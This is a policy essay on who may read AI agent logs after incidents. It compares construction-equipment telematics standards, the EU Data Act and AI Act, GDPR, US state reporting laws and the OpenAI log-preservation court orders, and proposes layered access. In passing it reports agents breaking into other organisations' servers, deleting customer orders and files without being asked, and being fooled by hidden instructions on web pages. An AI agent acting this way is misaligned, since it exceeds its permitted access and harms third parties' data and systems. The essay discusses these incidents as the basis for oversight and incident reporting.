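Anthropic's July report would have been on time if the deadline were counted from discovery. Anthropic found the three incidents on a Friday, notified the affected organisations on the Monday and published its account on the Thursday, the fourth business day after discovery. The oldest incident had gone unnoticed since April. Reporting deadlines do not shorten the time before an incident is discovered, and a duty to preserve evidence after an incident does not help if the harness has already deleted the log.

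SAFE has made little visible progress since. In September, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. Meanwhile, Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported that OpenAI had introduced its own scheme that month and disclosed six more incidents. Anthropic is also establishing a regular process, with its own criteria for what to report and when. If each developer decides what counts as an incident, their totals will be as hard to compare as idle times from different makes of bulldozer.

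### Flight recorders and hour meters

A harness is a less dependable recorder than a flight recorder. SAFE's supporters compare SAFE to aviation, and Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness "is the flight recorder" because it can see everything the agent does. But a flight recorder runs on every flight, while a Claude Code user can turn transcripts off. A harness can also miss what a separate script does after the agent starts it, and at AISI the first warning came from the network.

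The drafters' actual model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than a million reports from pilots and others. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* lists what makes people willing to contribute: NASA, which does not enforce the rules, holds the data; it removes names before reports enter the database; and those who report get immunity from certain penalties. SAFE promises confidentiality but has no safe harbour, which would legally protect a company that discloses a damaging incident.

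The alliance is betting that companies will take part anyway, as security teams already share information about attacks. There is some support for this, since Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents without any such protection, when the affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. However, nobody can tell how many companies found something similar and kept quiet. Agent logs are also harder to anonymise than a pilot's account, because file names, database addresses and prompt style can all identify the company.

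Telematics has avoided this problem because its data go to the machine's owner. The two arrangements differ in almost every practical respect:

| | Telematics standard | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The machine's owner | Analysts outside the company |
| Purpose | Managing machines | Learning from failures |
| Coverage | The whole fleet, all the time | A few incidents and near misses |
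| Content | Up to 19 readings and codes | Prompts, traces, tool calls, permissions |
| Risk to whoever supplies the data | Small | Lawsuits and lost customers |

SAFE would also pool incidents from many companies, whereas the telematics standard gives each owner access to its own fleet's data. Manufacturers lose very little by adopting the telematics standard, so it needed no safe harbour. An AI developer would similarly lose little by reporting running hours and costs to its customers. But the construction precedent is weak evidence of whether that developer would cooperate if it had to give an outside analyst the log of a break-in.

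The two uses can still share the same basic records. If deployers received routine records with common names, times and identifiers, an investigator could use them to find the right sessions and match them with other companies' logs. Access to the full text could stay more tightly controlled until an incident gave someone a reason to read it, though the text would be available only if the harness had recorded it and nobody had deleted it.

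## Who owns the records and who may read them

The AEMP's 2010 telematics specification allowed providers to release data only to the equipment's owner and barred third parties from pooling data from many owners. Lift and Access reported that the 2014 draft of its successor still prohibited disclosing data to other companies for pooling.

The 2020 edition keeps this aim but gives the owner more choice. ISO defines a customer application as one that belongs to the end user or an "assigned third-party developer", so a contractor can authorise a software firm to fetch its data. If 50 contractors authorise the same firm, that firm has 50 fleets' data on its servers. Integrators such as Proemion work this way. The aim in ISO's introduction doesn't bind the firm, so its contracts with the owners determine whether it may combine the 50 feeds.

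An organisation that owns or operates the machine counts as an end user. A rented excavator can therefore have two end users with different interests. The rental company wants to know when the excavator needs an oil change, and the contractor may not want the rental company to know where the excavator is working.

### Why owners and manufacturers feared pooled data

Stan Orr of the AEMP told Construction Equipment in 2013 that nobody minded a company pooling the data of its own 500 machines, but that pooling the data of 50 such companies worried both owners and manufacturers. Owners feared that a competitor might get the data and learn how they did business, while manufacturers feared unfair comparisons between makes. Some people also worried at first that users could alter how a machine ran, which would raise questions of warranty, liability and safety.

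Removing company names doesn't always keep a company's data private. Suppose only two quarry companies work in a county, and a benchmarking report gives their total diesel use last month as 60,000 litres. The company that used 25,000 litres can work out that its competitor used 35,000, and can then estimate how much rock the competitor moved.

The manufacturers' fear of comparison is harder to sympathise with, since buyers would like to know if one make's wheel loaders report twice as many faults as another's. But the comparison could mislead buyers, because manufacturers define faults differently and one make's machines may do heavier work.

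AI developers would have the same mixed motives. Pooled agent logs could show how often each developer's agents delete things without being asked. A developer whose customers give its agents riskier jobs would look worse than it deserved, and could reasonably object that the comparison was unfair. Developers with careless agents would probably make the same objection, even though the comparison would be fair to them.

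### Owning the data and controlling the server

Don Gengelbach of Mulzer Crushed Stone told the magazine that he had "the right to all that data if I own that piece of equipment". But the data were on the manufacturers' servers, and whoever runs a server can read, copy and delete what is on it. Ownership is also hard to apply to data, because two companies can hold the same reading of a machine's operating hours without either losing it.

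In its answers to a questionnaire about its farm platform, John Deere called data ownership "complicated and unclear" and control "the most important issue". Its customers decide which dealers and other companies can see the data in their accounts, but Deere has no control over what recipients do with the data once a customer has shared it. A customer who wants machine data deleted has to go through a dealer. Deere's agreements don't address what would happen to the data if another company bought Deere.

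Caterpillar's *Data Governance Statement* (2018) allows the company to use the information it collects for market research, product development and increasing sales, and to share it with component manufacturers that want to study how people use their products. The company may also use and disclose de-identified or aggregated information "for any purpose" unless the law requires otherwise.

The statement also covers devices on machines made by other companies. A contractor who connects Komatsu excavators to Caterpillar's software gives Caterpillar data about a rival's products and vouches that they have the authority to do so.

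The standard's drafters tried to keep outsiders from pooling data through the common format, but pooling still happened because each manufacturer could pool whatever data reached its own server. Caterpillar's newer *Connected Product Data and Related Service Data Information and Principles* tells customers that their information may go into benchmarking reports that compare fleets within an industry.

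### What the EU Data Act changed

Since September 12, 2025, the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has given users of connected products a legal right to the data those products generate and to have the data sent to a third party of their choice. Connected products collect data about their use or surroundings and can communicate them, so an excavator with telematics qualifies. Anyone who owns, rents or leases the excavator is a user. The "data holder" must hand over the data. A&O Shearman explain that the data holder is whoever controls access to the data. That may be an outside telematics provider instead of the manufacturer.

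The right covers more data than the standard requires. ISO leaves most data elements optional, while the Data Act covers all the raw data a holder can readily obtain, including data from built-in software that reports malfunctions. A European owner therefore has a good argument for getting fault codes free of charge, even from a provider that includes them only in certain packages. Article 3, reproduced in Eduverse's *Access by design and the user data-access and sharing rights*, also requires manufacturers to design products so that users can get the data "by default, easily, securely, free of charge". This design duty applies only to products that reach the market after September 12, 2026, so it doesn't cover most machines at work today.

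Manufacturers that hold the data now also need a licence from the user to use it, and they may share it with third parties only to fulfil their contract with that user, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The user may share the data with anyone for any purpose, so a contractor can send its data to an aggregator, regardless of the intent behind the 2010 specification. Most manufacturers will get their licence through terms that customers accept without much thought. But the law also forbids manufacturers to use the data to learn about a customer's finances or production methods in ways that could harm the customer's commercial position.

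In 2010 each provider could decide what to charge for access. Caterpillar now gives customers their readily available data through a free subscription to its VisionLink platform. It generally keeps the data available for 24 months and lists CSV, XLS, JSON and XML among its formats. Authorised third parties can fetch the data through the ISO 15143 interface, and Caterpillar may charge them reasonable compensation for this. The Data Act requires a commonly used, machine-readable format, but it doesn't require ISO's. Without the standard, a contractor who requests data from four manufacturers could receive spreadsheets with four different layouts.

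### What a data holder may keep back

The right does not cover inferred or derived data. It covers a hydraulic temperature, but not a prediction from the manufacturer's own algorithm that the pump will fail in three weeks. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, adds that the right covers only data generated or collected since the law began to apply. In principle, the right also excludes data that a machine processes locally and never transmits. If the records identify a driver, the owner needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

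A data holder can also refuse to protect a trade secret, but only in exceptional circumstances, and only if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage. The EU may soon make refusals easier. A draft from the Council, which represents the national governments, would drop the "exceptional circumstances" requirement and lower "highly likely" to "likely", according to Greenberg Traurig. It would also allow refusal where the secret could reach companies in countries with weaker protection. A committee draft in the European Parliament (2026) would keep refusal as a last resort, after technical and contractual safeguards.

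The Council agreed on its position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The two then have to negotiate, so the existing test still applies.

### Whether the Data Act reaches agent logs

The rules on machines will rarely cover AI agents. The definition quoted by DATUREX describes a connected product as an "item", and the law's examples are physical things such as vehicles and industrial machinery. Software can be covered as a "related service", but only if it is tied to a product's functions and can affect how the product behaves. An agent that sends commands to driverless dump trucks would probably qualify, but one that cleans a database would not unless a court treated it as a service for the computer it runs on, which seems a strained reading.

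The trucks' owner might still not get the whole log. The European Commission reads the exclusion for "content" as covering things akin to copyrightable material, usually meant for people to read, watch or listen to. A command to a truck isn't content, but a model's written reasoning might be. The model's developer could also argue that the reasoning is excluded because a proprietary algorithm derived it. The owner could then obtain the commands but not the reasoning, a division that rival developers might roughly accept anyway.

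The Data Act's rules on switching between cloud services look more promising. According to Gleiss Lutz, they cover software that customers use over the internet (software as a service). A departing customer can take the inputs, outputs and metadata that its use of the service generated, apart from the provider's trade secrets. Much of an agent log fits this description. However, Greenberg Traurig notes that lawyers disagree about how many such services the rules cover, and the Council has left the question open. The right is also designed for customers who are leaving, so it is of little use to an investigator when the deployer is staying with its supplier.

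Public bodies can also request data of any kind from companies in cases of exceptional need. The Council's draft would limit these requests almost entirely to public emergencies, which include major cybersecurity incidents. If agents caused a large enough incident, the authorities could ask for the developer's logs.

### Developers and deployers

If the deployer doesn't have the session files on its own disk, its access depends mostly on its contract with the developer. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though some customers could arrange for it to keep none. OpenAI and Anthropic both assigned their rights in outputs to business customers and by default did not train on those customers' data. Both also offered large customers an interface that let compliance staff fetch activity records. These interfaces are the closest equivalent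 for agents to the telematics feed, but each company uses its own format, and smaller customers may not be able to buy the plan that includes the interface.

When a deployer arranges for the developer to keep no records, it protects its secrets but also removes a copy that could contradict its account of events.

For individual users, the developer's copy of a session record can outlast their own. Under consumer terms introduced in 2025, Anthropic may keep session data, including data from Claude Code, for up to five years if the user allows training on it. Claude Code deletes the transcript on the user's disk after 30 days by default. If the user discovers a problem in the fourth month, only Anthropic may still have the record.

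### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act govern logs, but only for systems that the law classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, normally the developer, to keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which must also monitor the system while using it.

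None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on July 27 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, including machinery. The original date for these products was August 2, 2027, so an AI safety system in an excavator could come under the AI Act's logging rules a year later than first planned.

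An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's requirement that deployers keep logs doesn't take effect for another year. A coding agent or a database cleaner normally isn't high-risk.

Article 12 is also vague about what logs must contain. It requires records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum fields, such as the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. Birkholz and colleagues cite items from this list as reasons to record prompts and the people involved. The advice is sensible, but the list doesn't bind the maker of a hiring agent, who could argue that times, tool names and outcomes are enough. The European standards now in preparation may settle the question.

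### Employees, customers and others named in the log

An agent's log can contain the instructions an employee typed and the address of a customer whose order the agent looked up. Under the GDPR, the employee and the customer can each ask for a copy of their own personal data, but not for the whole log.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar kind of record in 2023. A customer and former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S wanted to know who had looked at their data. The court held that the customer could learn when and why the bank's staff had consulted the data, but generally not which employees had done so on the bank's instructions. If an agent reads a customer's file, the customer should also be able to find out when and why. The bank would have less reason to withhold which agent it was, because an agent has no privacy to protect.

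Uber drivers have used these requests as evidence to defend their employment rights, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), which reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute. The study concluded that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights. Under the original proposal, a company could refuse a request that someone was abusing for purposes other than data protection. An employee who requested an agent's log to contest a dismissal might then have to defend their motives before seeing it.

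The log can also be used against employees, because it records what they asked for, when, and how often they had to ask again. Telematics has a similar problem with cameras that detect driver fatigue. Caterpillar promises to use personally identifiable video only to provide and improve its products and services, a much narrower purpose than it allows itself for engine data. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff, and an agent log that records individual employees' prompts would very likely be one. Privacy law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a deployer needs a reason to store every transcript for a year.

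### The owner of the system that the agent acted on

A company whose server an agent has broken into has the weakest claim to the agent's log, although it may need the log most. The company has its own server's records but no general right to the agent's instructions, other tool calls or reasoning.

The Data Act follows the same principle for vehicles. The European Commission says that data a vehicle collects about ice or fog go to the vehicle's user, but driving on a road doesn't make someone a user of the road's sensors. Under a similar rule for agents, the deployer would get the log of everything its agent did on someone else's server, and the server's owner would get no additional data.

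The owner can ask the developer for information, and Anthropic's disclosures show that developers sometimes volunteer it. The owner can also sue, or hope that a regulator investigates. Privacy law can require a company to report a personal data breach, but a breach notice is much less informative than a list of commands.

### Regulators

Under the AI Act, a national authority can obtain the logs of a high-risk system from its provider by making a reasoned request. Birkholz and colleagues attribute this power to Article 19, but it is in Article 21. Like Article 19, Article 21 covers only logs under the provider's control, so an authority could not use it to obtain a session file that exists only on a deployer's disk.

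American states ask developers for reports instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model, but the developer does not have to attach a log.

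Few AI agent failures would qualify as critical safety incidents under the law. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The agent's deletion of 48,310 customer orders would fall well outside it. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably would too, because they caused no reported injuries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline for large developers to 72 hours. Both states put the duty to report on the developer, which may never learn of an incident if the agent runs on a deployer's computers and the developer keeps no logs.

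### Courts and the ChatGPT logs

Courts can order a company to preserve and hand over logs that no regulator has asked for. News organisations and authors sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and the news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete. The order affected consumer accounts and ordinary API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise accounts or the traffic of API customers whose data OpenAI never stored.

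OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs in this way ended on September 26, 2025, but the parties were already arguing about access to the old ones. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. It then asked to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, accepting that conversations with no copied articles could also be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

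A company that lost data to somebody else's agent could use the same procedures to get the agent's log, but it would have to sue first. American law generally requires people to preserve records only once they can reasonably expect litigation, so if Claude Code deletes a transcript on its ordinary 30-day schedule before anyone notices the damage, the deployer would normally face no penalty.

The ChatGPT orders also show that people cannot count on deletion for privacy. The people whose conversations were in the sample were not parties to the case, and some had already asked OpenAI to delete their chats.

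### Researchers

Researchers have no general right to read agent logs. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but no comparable law covers the records of agents working inside companies. METR's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic took place because both developers agreed to them.

Researchers can run agents themselves and study the logs, or persuade deployers to donate theirs. Both are useful, but neither gives a representative sample, because test sessions leave out real customers and companies are unlikely to donate logs of embarrassing incidents.

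### The case for owner-only access

If AI developers followed the telematics drafters, they would give each deployer its own logs, and everyone else would have to ask the deployer for access. This has advantages. Only the deployer knows which entries contain its customers' data or a working password. Every extra copy is another target for thieves. A deployer that expects outsiders to read its logs may also turn off any logging it can, so wider access rights could result in fewer records.

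The main disadvantage of keeping each company's records private is that some dangers are visible only in the combined records of many companies. Suppose agents make a particular mistake once in 100,000 sessions. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a year would see it about once a decade and might reasonably take it for a fluke. If 200 such companies pooled their records, they would see it about 20 times a year.

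Caterpillar can see when the same part fails in many customers' construction machines, because the data reach its server. An AI developer can spot repeated failures in its own agents only where it keeps the logs. Neither can see much of what happens to a rival's customers. This limit matters more for agents, because a web page with hidden instructions could fool agents from several developers at once, whereas a faulty Caterpillar pump mostly affects Caterpillar owners.

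Owner-only access would suit the routine uses the telematics standard served, such as tracking costs and maintenance, but would work poorly for learning about rare failures.

### Access in layers

One compromise is to give different readers different parts of the log:

| Layer | What it contains | Who could read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Sessions, running time, data sent out, irreversible deletions, payments | The deployer; an outside analyst, as totals for many companies | All the time |
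| Relevant entries | Tool calls that touched one outside system, with their results | The deployer and that system's owner | When the owner shows evidence of unauthorised access or damage |
| Full record | All text, standing instructions and any reasoning | An independent investigator, regulator or court | After a serious incident, by agreement or order |

The outside analyst would need a rule that it can publish a total only if at least ten companies contributed and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. This rule would have kept the two quarries from working out each other's fuel use.

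In the second layer, the owner of the damaged system would start the process, so the deployer could not keep the matter quiet by deciding that nothing serious had happened. The owner would first have to produce entries from its own records, such as the time, the account and the number of rows deleted, to discourage competitors from inventing complaints. The deployer would then hand over the matching tool calls. The deployer might still redact too much and call it confidential, so an independent person would need to check the redactions against the original.

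Counts alone could miss the incidents that matter most. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts started with web addresses in the text, which totals would not include. Researchers could partly solve this by writing a query that each deployer runs on its own servers, sending back only the number of matches. The European Union encourages this approach in the Data Act's introductory recitals, which mention technology that brings algorithms to the data to avoid unnecessary copying. A common log format would make this much easier, because the same query would work on every deployer's logs. But researchers would have to trust each deployer to run the query honestly on a complete log.

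Trade secrets would cause repeated disputes. A developer could object that the third layer exposes its standing instructions. If the EU does lower the threshold for refusing to share data under the Data Act, developers will probably ask for a similar exception in any law on agent logs. An investigator could read the material at the developer's offices and leave without a copy, as METR's team did at OpenAI. That protects the secret reasonably well, but it lets the developer influence what the public learns.

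Small deployers have a fairer complaint, because a company with two programmers and one agent cannot run queries for outside analysts or pay someone to check redactions. The developer or a monitoring firm would have to do this for it, and would then hold the logs of many companies in one place, which the telematics drafters wanted to avoid.

Deployers and developers could arrange the first layer by contract, since totals reveal little and most customers already want them. The other two layers need a legal duty, because a deployer has no contract with the owner of a server that its agent attacks by mistake and is unlikely to volunteer the evidence.
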